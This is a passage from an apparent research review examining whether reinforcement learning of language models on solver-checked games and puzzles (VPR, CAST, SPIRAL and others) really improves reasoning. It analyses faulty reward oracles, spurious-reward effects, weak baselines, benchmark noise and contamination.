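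However, the size of CAST's lead depends on the baseline. GRPO beat DAPO by 21 points in Rush Hour but lost to it by 20 in Minesweeper, so the ranking of outcome-only methods changes with the game. Against the best rival in each game, CAST's lead at the trained difficulty shrinks to 4.4 points in Sokoban and 10.9 in Rush Hour, and stays at 14.9 in Minesweeper. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also switched off a standard part of DAPO that discards groups of plays with identical results. When every play in most groups fails, replacing those groups with more informative ones could have narrowed CAST's lead.

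The harder boards test near transfer, and part of what the model learned clearly carries over to them. In Rush Hour, success on harder boards rose from 0.5% to 39.5%. Memorization could not explain this gain, because the test boards were new and had nine vehicles instead of seven. The effect was weaker in Minesweeper, where the trained model won 44.7% of boards at the trained difficulty and 11.0% of the harder ones.

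Larger models lost less when the difficulty rose. Averaged over the three games, the trained four-billion-parameter model beat two of the six commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash (58.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (50.4%), at the difficulty it trained on. On harder boards it averaged 28.4%, below all six, so some of its skill is probably specific to the size and density of the boards it trained on. Smaller models can drop even more steeply. In one RAGEN experiment, a half-billion-parameter model solved 21.48% of ordinary Sokoban rooms after training on them, but 2.34% of larger ones.

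### What a faulty oracle does

An oracle can be wrong, and *Checking the Checkers* warns that GRPO reinforces any answer the reward program accepts, even a wrong one. Yuan and colleagues tested this in both versions of their paper.

In the first version, the Tic-Tac-Toe oracle was weakened by limiting its Monte Carlo search to 100 simulations. The model trained on this oracle's advice played worse than the untrained model.

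In the revised version, they corrupted the Sokoban oracle by giving each legal candidate move a fixed probability of having its reward swapped. When that happened, an accepted move got the reward meant for other legal moves, and any other legal move got the reward meant for accepted ones. Illegal moves still got −1.

| Share of labels flipped | Sokoban success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 28.4% |
| 20% | 14.6% |
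| 40% | 16.8% |
| Untrained model | 5.2% |

Flipping 20% of the labels removed more than half of the gain, but flipping 40% did no further damage. The score was slightly higher with 40% flipped (16.8%) than with 20% (14.6%), but a difference that small could easily arise by chance in 500 test games, so it isn't evidence that more errors are better. The experiment also doesn't establish how the harm grows with the error rate.

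A theoretical result helps explain why the model still improved. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes GRPO with random errors and finds that the direction of learning depends on

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected).

Errors mainly slow learning as long as J is above zero, but the model gets steadily worse if J falls below zero. Flipping 20% of the labels gives J = 0.6 and flipping 40% gives J = 0.2, so the model should improve in both cases, but more slowly at 40%. The Sokoban results do not show this slower improvement. Some of the improvement may have come from the penalty for illegal moves, which stayed correct in both runs.

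Comparing four responses at a time also makes random labeling errors more disruptive than their frequency suggests. If all four contain the same good move, a correct oracle gives them equal scores and the program drops the group. If the oracle instead mislabels each response independently with a probability of 20%, the scores differ in 59% of such groups, and the update favors some responses over others even though their moves are the same. With a probability of 40%, this happens in 84% of them. As the model improves, more of its groups consist entirely of good moves, so this noise makes up a larger share of the training signal.

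Yuan and colleagues prove that, in a simpler setting where moves are only accepted or rejected, the error in the average update is at most proportional to the share of wrong labels. In the worst case, all the errors push the model in the same direction, but the errors from randomly flipped labels mostly cancel out.

A search that stops too early can misjudge the same position every time, for example by preferring the losing corner in Tic-Tac-Toe. J is then below zero for that position, even if the oracle is right about most others, and more training reinforces the error. This could explain why the weak search pushed the model below its starting level while random flips did not, although the experiments also differed in their games and update rules.

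An approximate oracle does not always do harm. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues replaced the exact Rush Hour solver with their learned value network, success on the monitoring boards ended only slightly below the run with the exact solver and above all the outcome-only baselines. CAST also keeps the true result of each game in its reward, so when the network misjudged a move, the model still had a correct signal if some of the eight plays succeeded.

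## When a higher benchmark score is a real gain in reasoning

A model that scores higher on a science exam after training on games may have become better at reasoning, but it may only have learned to write its answer where the scoring program can read it, or been lucky on a few questions. The first thing to check is the model's score before the training, since a test that understated its ability at that point can make the gain look large.

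### Answers the scoring program can't read

Two papers tested Qwen3-4B-Base, which has had no instruction training, on the same two benchmarks before training it on games. Yuan and colleagues, in the revised version of their paper, tested it zero-shot, meaning without worked examples in the prompt. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) included a few worked examples in *SPIRAL*, a study of models that play simple games against themselves.

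| Qwen3-4B-Base before training | No examples (revised VPR) | With examples (SPIRAL) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 6.97% | 30.6% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 17.01% | 47.2% | slightly over 10% |

Most of the model's replies probably contained no answer that the scoring program could read, because the model scored 6.97% on four-option questions, and even a model that knew no science would get about 25% by guessing. If the readable replies were right 30.6% of the time, only about 23% of all replies were readable. Any training that requires a fixed answer format could then raise the score by more than 20 points without improving the model's reasoning.

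After training, the SPIRAL model scored 40.1% on GPQA-Diamond without examples. That is 9.5 points above the baseline in the same paper, but it would be 33 points above the baseline in the revised VPR paper. The smaller gain is a much better estimate of how much the model learned about answering science questions. The SPIRAL paper is less clear about whether its baselines on the mathematics benchmarks used examples. Its results table marks only the GPQA and MMLU-Pro baselines as using them, but a footnote suggests that the base model always received them.

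The instruction-trained version of the same model is also a useful baseline. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues retested many published models under uniform conditions. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the older Qwen2.5-7B from 64.6% to 77.9% on MATH-500, but that was only 0.8 points above the 77.1% scored by the instruction-trained version, which was already available to download.

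### Answers cut off before the end

The first version of Yuan and colleagues' paper tests Qwen3-4B, an instruction-trained model, in thinking mode, where it can reason at length before it answers. They report that the model scored 30.00% on AIME 2024 before any training on games. Alibaba, which developed the model, reports 73.8% in the Qwen3 technical report (2025).

| Qwen3-4B | First version of VPR, thinking on | Qwen3 report, thinking on | Qwen3 report, thinking off |
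|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.00% | 73.8% | 25.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.33% | 65.6% | 19.1% |
| MATH-500 | 84.40% | 97.0% | 84.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 43.11% | 55.9% | 41.7% |

All four scores in the first version are within five points of the developers' results with thinking off, so thinking mode may have been off during the tests. A limit on response length could also have lowered the scores, since a response that stops before the final answer scores zero. The developers allowed 38,912 tokens per AIME response. Yuan and colleagues allowed 16,384 in the revised version of their paper, and the first version doesn't state a limit for its benchmark tests.

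Suppose finished responses are right 73.8% of the time and unfinished ones are always wrong. A score of 30.00% then means that the length limit cut off about 59% of responses. If training on games made the model's responses slightly shorter and that share fell to 55%, its score would rise to 33.2% without any better reasoning. The model trained on Tic-Tac-Toe scored 33.33%, and it had been told to keep its thinking concise during games. But the match may be a coincidence, because shorter responses should also have raised its MATH-500 score, which fell slightly. Researchers could settle whether shorter responses explain the gain by reporting how many responses reached the limit before and after training.

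### How much a score moves by chance

An AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.33 points. If a model has an average chance p of solving each of n questions and tries each question once, the standard error of its score is approximately

√(p(1 − p) / n).

This is the typical difference between the measured score and the score the model would get on infinitely many similar questions. The table shows the formula's results for the untrained model's scores in the first version.

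| Benchmark | Questions | Value of one question | Standard error of a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 3.33 points | 8.4 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 0.51 points | 3.5 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.20 points | 1.6 points |
| MMLU-Pro | about 12,000 | 0.01 points | 0.4 points |

Repeating the test removes only some of this uncertainty. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem in one run and miss it in the next. Averaging over K runs reduces that variation, but a different set of 30 problems might still suit the model better or worse. If p_i is the model's chance of solving question i, the standard error of the average is

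√((V + W/K) / n),

where V is the variance of p_i between questions and W is the average of p_i(1 − p_i). In ten runs on AIME 2024, the untrained model's scores had a standard deviation of 7.21 points, which implies that W is about 0.16 and V about 0.05. The standard error therefore falls from 8.4 points with one run to 4.8 with ten, and no number of runs can bring it below 4.2.

When two models answer the same questions, researchers can take the difference between their scores on each question and calculate the standard error from the spread of those differences. Taking differences cancels out part of the variation between questions, because a hard problem tends to be hard for both models. The calculation requires results for individual questions, which papers often leave out.

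Variation between runs can explain a small gain. The score on AIME 2024 rose from 30.00% to 33.33%, and the standard deviations in the first version give a standard error of 2.8 points for the difference. If training had changed nothing, a difference at least this large would appear nearly one time in four.

Training is also random, so repeating it from the start with the same recipe gives a somewhat different model each time. If the scores of these models have a standard deviation of s, averaging over M of them leaves an error of s/√M from this source. A team that trains only one model cannot estimate s. Most error bars in this literature leave this error out because they cover only repeated tests of one model, though the CAST experiments are an exception.

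Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, and scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points between runs of the same model. Moving a model to a different computer cluster changed its score by up to 8 points. They also retested Open-RS, a set of three small models whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning. Over ten runs on AIME 2024, the three averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from. DeepScaleR, another model with the same starting point, did improve in the retest, scoring 37.0% on AIME 2024 and rising from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025. Small gains can therefore be real, but confirming them takes many runs.

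### When random rewards raise the score

Some gains are too large to be noise but are still weak evidence that the reward was a good one. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO on mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points. Rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong one raised it by 24.1 points, and deciding each reward by a coin flip raised it by 21.4.

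Part of the explanation is that the model already wrote Python code in 65.0% of its responses before training, although it had no way to run it. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for those without. Training with coin-flip rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. Forcing the untrained model to begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15.0 points, but the same sentence lowered the score of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

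Random rewards strengthen a habit even though they should push each response up as often as down. Shao and colleagues trace this to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can move the probability of a word. With a typical limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 1% can rise to about 1.2% before the update stops pushing it. A word at 90% would have to reach 108% to hit the limit, so the limit never stops its rise. Clipping therefore restrains increases for rare words but not for common ones, and the model drifts towards what it already tended to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards raised the score in some training runs and lowered it in others, depending on the random seed, so a single run can be misleading.

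Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar drift in a much simpler problem, a choice between two slot machines with the same average payout. Training with GRPO made the policy favor whichever machine it had initially chosen more often, while training with REINFORCE, an older and simpler method, did not.

These gains depend heavily on the model. In the experiments of Shao and colleagues, wrong and random rewards almost never helped the Llama models or OLMo2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Both versions of Yuan and colleagues' paper use Qwen models, and the first version uses clipping. Their results therefore need a comparison with random rewards, although Qwen3 is a newer generation and may respond differently. In a similar comparison in the first version, a weak search supplied the Tic-Tac-Toe rewards, and every general benchmark score fell below the untrained model's.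 Not every reward, then, improves Qwen3-4B.

For claims about reasoning, it matters whether training taught the model something new or made it use its best habit more often, though a user may not care. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues observe that existing base models solve nearly every question in MATH-500 and AIME 2024 given enough attempts, such as 1,024 per question. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent at finding solutions it could already find. The AIME evidence is weaker than it looks because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

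### Were the baselines too low?

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu critiqued seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They found that most of the papers reported much lower scores for the untrained models than the models' developers or independent testers had measured. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in a better test. They argue that much of the improvement could have been achieved without training, by using better prompts, suitable sampling settings, a longer output limit or a program that recognizes more answer formats.

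Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on MATH-500 show how much depends on the starting point. The score for an irrelevant prompt comes from *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the *Spurious Rewards* team.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained, default prompt (Shao and colleagues) | 49.4% |
| Untrained, retested by Hochlehnert and colleagues | 64.3% |
| Untrained, told to use Python | 64.4% |
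| Untrained, irrelevant prompt | about 69% |
| Trained with a reward for any answer in a box | 63.2% |
| Trained with random rewards | 70.8% |
| Trained with rewards for correct answers | 78.5% |

If the untrained model's true level is 64.3%, random rewards added 6.5 points instead of 21.4, and rewards for correct answers added 14.2 instead of 29.1. The model rewarded just for putting an answer in a box gained nothing.

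However, this calculation mixes scores from different test set-ups. Better settings might also have raised the trained models' scores, which would restore some of the lost gain. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures without retesting the trained models, so they showed that the reported gains are unreliable, not that the true gains are zero. They also relied partly on retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, a team that included Prabhu.

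Shao and colleagues had themselves reported that the model is very sensitive to prompts. In their revised abstract of February 2026, they keep the 21.4-point figure but warn that large gains on Qwen models can arise without any real improvement in capability. The two sides now nearly agree on how to read such gains, although they still explain them differently.

### Picking the best of many results

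The choice of checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, can change a paper's conclusion. In the *Spurious Rewards* experiments, the model rewarded for boxed answers scored 71.4% after 150 updates, and the model given random rewards scored 65.0%. After 300 updates, the first had fallen to 63.2% and the second had risen to 70.8%.

Picking the checkpoint with the best benchmark score also biases that score upward. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each one's average on AIME 2024 has a standard error of 2.3 points from variation between runs. The best of the ten will score about 3.5 points too high on average, which is more than one problem. Choosing the checkpoint on separate questions, or fixing the number of updates in advance, avoids this bias.

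Testing on many benchmarks creates a similar problem. The first version of Yuan and colleagues' paper compares three VPR models with the untrained model on seven general benchmarks, which makes 21 comparisons. If training had no effect, about one would still pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Scores rose in 18 of the 21, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons would give, because all three models share one set of baseline scores. If the untrained model scored low on one benchmark by chance, all three VPR models would seem to improve there.

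### Questions the model has already seen

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) presents evidence that some benchmark questions were in Qwen2.5's training data. Given the first 40% of a problem from MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then solved it, while Llama-3.1-8B invented a different ending and got the wrong answer. The paper also reports training with several kinds of reward, including rewards decided by coin flip and rewards given only for wrong answers. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized, only correct rewards brought steady improvement.

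Gains are also smaller on newer exams. In the *Spurious Rewards* experiments, random and wrong rewards each raised the AIME 2024 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, the rewards that did not use correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a similar pattern in LIMR, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning. It scored 10 points more than its base model on AIME 2024 and about one point less on AIME 2025. Memorization would explain this pattern, but the newer exam was also much harder for these models, so fewer of its problems were within their reach.

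The debate over random rewards and memorization continues. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studies random rewards on training problems that it considers uncontaminated because the datasets are not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. But that list may be incomplete, and the test problems may be contaminated even if the training problems are not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches for the layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. It treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. This partly assumes its conclusion, since a model that had learned to reason better would also get more questions right.

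A model trained only on games sees no benchmark questions during that training, so contamination can't directly cause its gain. But the training may make the model better at retrieving answers it has already memorized, which could raise its score without any improvement in reasoning. Testing on questions that are new to the model can distinguish the two. The AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, two months before Qwen3's release, so its questions may have been in that model's training data. The February 2026 exam would have been a safer choice for papers from May 2026 onwards.

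### Controls that separate the explanations

Training can also change how much computation a model uses during the test. If responses become twice as long, a fair comparison gives the untrained model a similar budget, for example by sampling twice as many answers and taking a vote. Comparisons between training methods also need similar amounts of generated text and numbers of updates, because a method that uses more of either may score higher for that reason alone.

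The other explanations require extra training runs. The table shows how each control would work for a model trained on games.

| Control | What researchers do | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Format-only training | Reward every legal, readable move equally, however bad it is | The model learned only to give readable answers |
| Random reward | Decide each move's reward by a coin flip | Training strengthened habits the model already had |
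| Equal compute on other data | Spend the same computation on mathematics problems, for example | Any similar training would have helped as much |
| Several training seeds | Repeat the whole training from the start | One training run was lucky |
| Several model families | Repeat the experiment on models such as Llama or OLMo | The gain depends on a peculiarity of Qwen |

Format-only training is an imperfect control because it can change more than format. In the *Spurious Rewards* experiments, rewarding boxed answers also made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write more code, and the gain disappeared when the reward excluded responses with code. If a format reward raises the benchmark score as much as the real reward does, researchers can conclude that rewarding good moves was unnecessary for the gain, but not that the gain came only from learning the format.

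Existing studies use some of these controls. The revised version of Yuan and colleagues' paper includes a model trained only on mathematics. Liu and colleagues saw no benefit from training against an opponent that played at random, and they take this as evidence against the random-reward explanation. The evidence is only partial, because the rewards still depended on how the model played. Liu and colleagues also tested several model families. The average gain over eight benchmarks was 10.5 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 2.0 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the Llama model was already instruction-tuned, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model family.

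Computing time is one reason few teams run the full set. Training a four-billion-parameter model in the SPIRAL experiments took eight high-end processors about 25 hours, or 200 processor-hours. Training five models with real rewards and five with random ones would take about 2,000. If scores for models trained by the same recipe have a standard deviation of two points, the estimated effect of the real reward would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, and a real gain of three points would be detectable in most cases.

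## Transfer from solver-checked puzzles to mathematics and general reasoning

Yuan and colleagues measured far transfer in two ways. In the first version of their paper, they trained Qwen3-4B on a single game and checked whether its scores on general benchmarks rose. In the revised version, all training included mathematics, so the experiment measured what games add to mathematics training. The first design isolates transfer better, but the second is closer to how a developer would use games, alongside other training data.

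### One game at a time

The first version reports results for separate models trained on Tic-Tac-Toe, Sudoku and Minesweeper. The averages below give equal weight to seven benchmarks.

| Training (first version) | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.92 | |
| Tic-Tac-Toe, VPR | 62.16 | +1.24 |
| Sudoku, VPR | 62.34 | +1.42 |
| Minesweeper, VPR | 62.59 | +1.67 |
| Outcome reward, range across games | 61.21 to 61.45 | +0.29 to +0.53 |
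| Tic-Tac-Toe, VPR with a weak oracle | 58.48 | −2.44 |

With a good oracle, training on each game raised the average, and move-level rewards raised it more than outcome rewards did. But the gains were small. Solving one more problem on one AIME adds 0.48 points to the average of seven, so the gains from outcome rewards equal about one AIME problem, and the gains from VPR equal between two and a half and three and a half.

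Variation between test runs can produce changes of this size. The standard error of a difference on AIME 2024 is 2.8 points, which on its own gives the change in the average a standard error of 0.4 points. If AIME 2025 is equally noisy, including it and GPQA-Diamond raises that to about 0.6. The VPR gains are then two to two and a half standard errors, and the gains from outcome rewards are less than one. These estimates don't include random variation between training runs.

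The gains are also uneven across benchmarks. Sudoku training added 9.9 points in total across the seven benchmarks, 7.1 of them on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, where the score rose from 43.11% to 50.17%. The other six gained 2.9 points between them, an average of about half a point each. Tic-Tac-Toe training added 8.7 points in total, 3.3 of them on AIME 2024, where the rise was only about 1.2 standard errors. Scores on MATH-500, a steadier measure of mathematical skill, fell slightly after training on either game.

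### The jump on GPQA-Diamond

A rise of 7.06 points means about 14 more right answers out of 198. It is roughly 3.5 standard errors of run noise, which chance alone would produce about once in 2,000 comparisons. Across the 21 comparisons in the first version, the probability of seeing at least one such rise by chance is still only about 1 in 100, so something about this model probably did change.

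Practice at elimination might explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond. Solving a Sudoku consists largely of ruling out digits, and practising this might also make a model better at ruling out wrong options in a multiple-choice question. But MMLU-Pro is also multiple choice, and it probably did not improve by a comparable amount, since it is one of the six benchmarks that gained only 2.9 points between them. Elimination could still matter more on GPQA-Diamond, where the questions are harder and the model more often lacks the knowledge to answer directly.

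Another possible explanation is that the length limit cut off fewer answers. If finished answers are right 55.9% of the time, as in Alibaba's own test, and unfinished ones never are, a fall in the share of unfinished answers from 23% to 10% would explain the whole gain. But AIME answers tend to be longer, so the same change should have raised both AIME scores too, and both are among the six benchmarks whose scores hardly changed.

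Neither explanation fits the results well, and the gain may still be due to a lucky training run. Training several Sudoku models from scratch would show whether the gain recurs, and sorting the 198 questions by whether the model finished its answer would test the second explanation.

### What a weak oracle did outside the game

Training with the weakened Tic-Tac-Toe oracle lowered the average to 58.48, which is 2.44 points below the untrained model and 3.68 below the model trained with the stronger oracle. The weakened oracle's bad advice lowered the average about twice as much as the stronger oracle's advice raised it (1.24 points).

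Both models practised the same game in the same answer format, so if practice with the format were enough to raise benchmark scores, the model with the weak oracle should have gained too. But the comparison doesn't show that good moves taught the model with the strong oracle to reason. Training that rewards losing moves may damage abilities that harmless training would leave intact, and a model rewarded for any legal move might have gained as much as the one with the strong oracle.

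This evidence also comes from only one pair of models in the simplest game. In the revised version, Yuan and colleagues corrupt the Sokoban oracle but report only the effect on Sokoban itself.

### Seven puzzles and seven mathematics tests

*LogicPuzzleRL* (Wong, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment much like the first version of VPR, but with more puzzles and tests only in mathematics. The puzzles include Sudoku, magic squares, nonograms (grids that the player shades according to number clues), sums with letters in place of digits, and riddles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The researchers trained a separate model on each puzzle and another on all seven, moving to harder puzzles as accuracy rose. The introduction describes a simple right-or-wrong reward, while the method section adds rewards for the format and for correct intermediate steps. The paper never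 names the base model. That model already scores 92.34% on GSM8K, so unreadable answers were probably not a large problem.

Training on all seven puzzles raised the average by 3.66 points, from 44.51% to 48.17%. The table breaks down the gain by test, using question counts inferred from the reported percentages.

| Test | Questions | Untrained | All seven puzzles | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
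| AIME 2024 | 30 | 13.33% | 20.00% | +2 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 47.50% | 55.00% | +3 |
| Gaokao 2024 | 91 | 32.97% | 47.25% | +13 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 66.34% | 67.26% | +46 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 92.34% | 91.58% | −10 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 32.59% | 31.85% | −5 |
| Minerva-MATH | 272 | 26.47% | 24.26% | −6 |

The three smallest tests, with 161 questions in total, account for the entire gain in the average. Across all 7,427 questions, the trained model got 43 more right, an improvement of 0.6 percentage points. The improvement on MATH is about one standard error. The strongest result, on questions from Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, is about two standard errors, but with seven tests, at least one is more likely to reach that level by chance. Every score corresponds to a whole number of right answers, which suggests that Wong and colleagues ran each test once. They call their improvements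 statistically significant, but their results table has no error bars.

The models trained on single puzzles did less well. Training on Sudoku raised the average by 0.38 points because the model solved two more AMC problems and five more Gaokao questions, but the other five scores fell. Nonograms raised the average most, by 2.31 points. Zebra puzzles, in which the solver matches people to houses and habits from a list of clues, lowered it by 0.56. All eight trained models scored below the untrained one on Minerva-MATH, and none scored above it on OlympiadBench.

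Wong and colleagues find that the benefit is largest on medium-difficulty problems and disappears on easy and very hard ones. They offer a plausible explanation: systematic elimination and chains of deduction help on medium problems, while easy ones need only recall and the hardest need special tricks. But almost any improvement would tend to show this pattern, because a model has the most room to gain on problems it solves some of the time.

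### Adding games to mathematics training

In the revised version, Yuan and colleagues train three models from Qwen3-4B-Base. The first uses only DAPO-Math-17k, a set of mathematics problems with checkable answers. The second adds Sokoban, Sudoku and Minesweeper with outcome rewards, and the third adds the same games with VPR. All three receive 100 updates, each with 64 mathematics problems and eight answers per problem. For the VPR model, each update also includes six Sokoban boards, eight Sudokus and eighteen Minesweeper boards.

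| Benchmark (revised version) | Test runs | Mathematics only | With outcome-rewarded games | With VPR games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3 | 91.38 | 91.89 | 92.47 |
| MATH-500 | 5 | 78.88 | 81.20 | 81.36 |
| AIME 2024 | 32 | 19.06 | 17.71 | 22.50 |
| AIME 2025 | 32 | 19.38 | 17.19 | 19.69 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 5 | 35.45 | 38.08 | 38.18 |
| BBH | 1 | 43.65 | 54.23 | 58.07 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1 | 57.60 | 58.91 | 56.95 |
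| Average | | 49.34 | 51.32 | 52.75 |
| Average without BBH | | 50.29 | 50.83 | 51.86 |

The untrained model averages 29.47, but many of its answers were probably unreadable, so the model trained only on mathematics is the better baseline. Compared with that baseline, games with outcome rewards add 1.98 points and games with VPR add 3.41.

Some of the smaller gains are larger than the noise between runs. After training with VPR games, the model solves about 12 more of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a gain of nearly four standard errors, and its gain on GSM8K is equally clear. In the first version, by contrast, the MATH-500 score fell slightly after training on Sudoku or Tic-Tac-Toe alone. The 3.4-point gain on AIME 2024 is about three standard errors, but the AIME 2025 score did not change. This rise on only the older exam resembles the pattern Hochlehnert and colleagues saw in a model trained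 on mathematics, though a difference between two sets of 30 problems may mean little.

VPR's lead over outcome rewards, by contrast, comes mostly from the two AIME exams, which account for 7.3 of the 10.0 points when the lead is summed over the seven benchmarks. Part of that 7.3-point difference arises because the outcome-rewarded model scores below the mathematics-only model on both exams. On MMLU-Pro, the broadest test of knowledge, the outcome-rewarded model beats the VPR model by about two points, or three standard errors.

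GPQA-Diamond offers a partial check on the large gain in the first version. On this benchmark, training on games adds 2.7 points with VPR and 2.6 with outcome rewards. If skill at ruling out digits had caused the earlier gain, VPR should add more than outcome rewards, because it produced much stronger Sudoku players when Yuan and colleagues trained on that game alone. The two gains are nearly equal, although eight Sudokus per update may be too few for a difference to appear.

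The models also differ in how much training they received. The mathematics part of each update produces 512 responses. Eight Sudokus with 40 turns each and four candidates per turn would produce another 1,280, before counting the other two games. The game training was therefore added to the full mathematics training. The experiment has no control model trained on more mathematics with the same extra computation, and each model comes from a single training run.

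### How much of the gain is BBH

BBH accounts for 14.4 (61%) of the 23.8 points by which the VPR model leads the mathematics-only model. For the model trained with outcome-rewarded games, BBH accounts for 77% of the lead. Without BBH, VPR games raise the average by 1.57 points and outcome-rewarded games raise it by 0.54.

Yuan and colleagues ran BBH only once. The benchmark has over 6,000 questions, so a single run has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Chance is a smaller concern than what the questions ask and how a model must answer them.

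Many of the 23 BBH tasks are small puzzles. For example, the solver may have to put objects in order from a list of clues, work out who is telling the truth when people make claims about each other, or follow directions to see whether a walker ends up at the starting point. Other tasks, such as recognizing sarcasm or recommending films, have little to do with puzzles. Designers of puzzle collections draw on the same material. *Enigmata* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) contains 36 kinds of puzzles, including Sudoku, Minesweeper and Tic-Tac-Toe. According to the breakdown of its test set in *SAT-RL* (2026), it also includes a symbolic task from BIG-bench, the larger collection that BBH was drawn from.

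For a model trained on Sudoku and Sokoban, BBH therefore partly tests fairly near transfer. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* reports a similar difference between benchmarks. Replacing Enigmata puzzles with automatically developed variants raised scores by 5.5 points on BBH and 3.0 on AIME 2025.

Answer format may also have contributed. BBH tasks variously require letters, yes or no, single words or sorted lists. Mathematics training rewards only the kinds of answers found in mathematics problems, whereas the game prompts require the model to follow each game's format. The untrained model's score of 14.71% suggests that many of its answers were unreadable, and some of those failures could have persisted after mathematics training. The mathematics-only model did as well as the others on MMLU-Pro, which uses lettered options, so any remaining format problem would lie in the less usual formats.

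Scores for each of the 23 tasks would help distinguish these explanations. If the gain came from reasoning practised in the games, the ordering and truth-telling tasks should have improved most, and the sarcasm task hardly at all. The solver's judgment of each move seems to matter less for BBH, since training on the games with outcome rewards alone produced 73% of the gain.

### Training on puzzles alone

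The revised VPR experiment has no model trained only on games, so it cannot show the effect of games without mathematics. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *When Domains Interact*, using puzzles instead of games. They also started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used GRPO to train separate models on mathematics, science, liar-and-truth-teller riddles, and Enigmata puzzles, with 5,000 problems for each. The puzzles need a single reply, not a series of moves, and the reward is for the final answer.

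| Trained on | MATH-500 | GPQA | Enigmata puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6% → 66.3% | 10.66% → 19.61% | 2.05% → 5.85% |
| Science | 41.8% → 62.6% | 9.64% → 36.92% | 1.54% → 3.85% |
| Riddles | 36.4% → 60.6% | 8.12% → 21.50% | 2.82% → 6.21% |
| Puzzles | 40.2% → 58.4% | 10.66% → 29.20% | 2.31% → 29.04% |

Training on puzzles alone raised the MATH-500 score by 18 points and the GPQA score by almost 19. But any training had a similar effect on mathematics, and the starting scores are suspiciously low. In the revised VPR paper, the same base model solves 67.20% of MATH-500 with no training, more than the puzzle-trained model reaches here. On GPQA, the model tested here starts below the 25% expected from guessing and ends only slightly above it. Most of these gains could therefore come from learning to finish an answer and present it in a readable form.

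Yang and colleagues suggest instead that the model saw a lot of mathematics before this training, and that practice in any subject activates that knowledge. The two accounts overlap, because a model that learns to give complete answers will seem to have suddenly regained its mathematical ability. The scores Yang and colleagues report also vary with the method of testing. The mathematics-trained model scores 66.3% in the training log and 82.8% in a separate evaluation.

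*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports a gain that is harder to explain by format. After supervised and reinforcement training on puzzles, models with seven billion parameters solved 36.0% of hard olympiad problems at least once in 32 attempts, up from 16.0%.

### Does the order of training matter?

Yang and colleagues also trained models on two subjects in sequence. A model trained only on mathematics solved 82.8% of MATH-500. Further training on puzzles lowered this to 78.8%, and training on puzzles before mathematics gave 79.7%. Puzzles changed the science score by less than a point in either order.

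In the revised VPR experiment, by contrast, the MATH-500 score rose by 2.5 points. Every update in that experiment included both mathematics and games. Mixing them plausibly protects performance in mathematics, because each update still rewards correct answers to mathematics problems. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing, because the two experiments also differ in other ways, including the type of puzzle and the reward. *SynLogic*, which generates logic puzzles for training, also combines them with mathematics and code.

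Mixing puzzles with mathematics problems did not help in the main *Enigmata* experiment. Chen and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is much larger than the models in the other studies. They first trained it to copy correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1, half to puzzles and half to mathematics problems. Then they used reinforcement learning on equal shares of puzzles and older AIME problems, with a program checking each final answer.

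| Qwen2.5-32B | Enigmata puzzles | KOR-Bench (other puzzles) | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.6% | 54.7% | 16.6% |
| After copying solutions | 46.6% | 61.0% | 62.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 62.6% | 65.0% | 60.6% |

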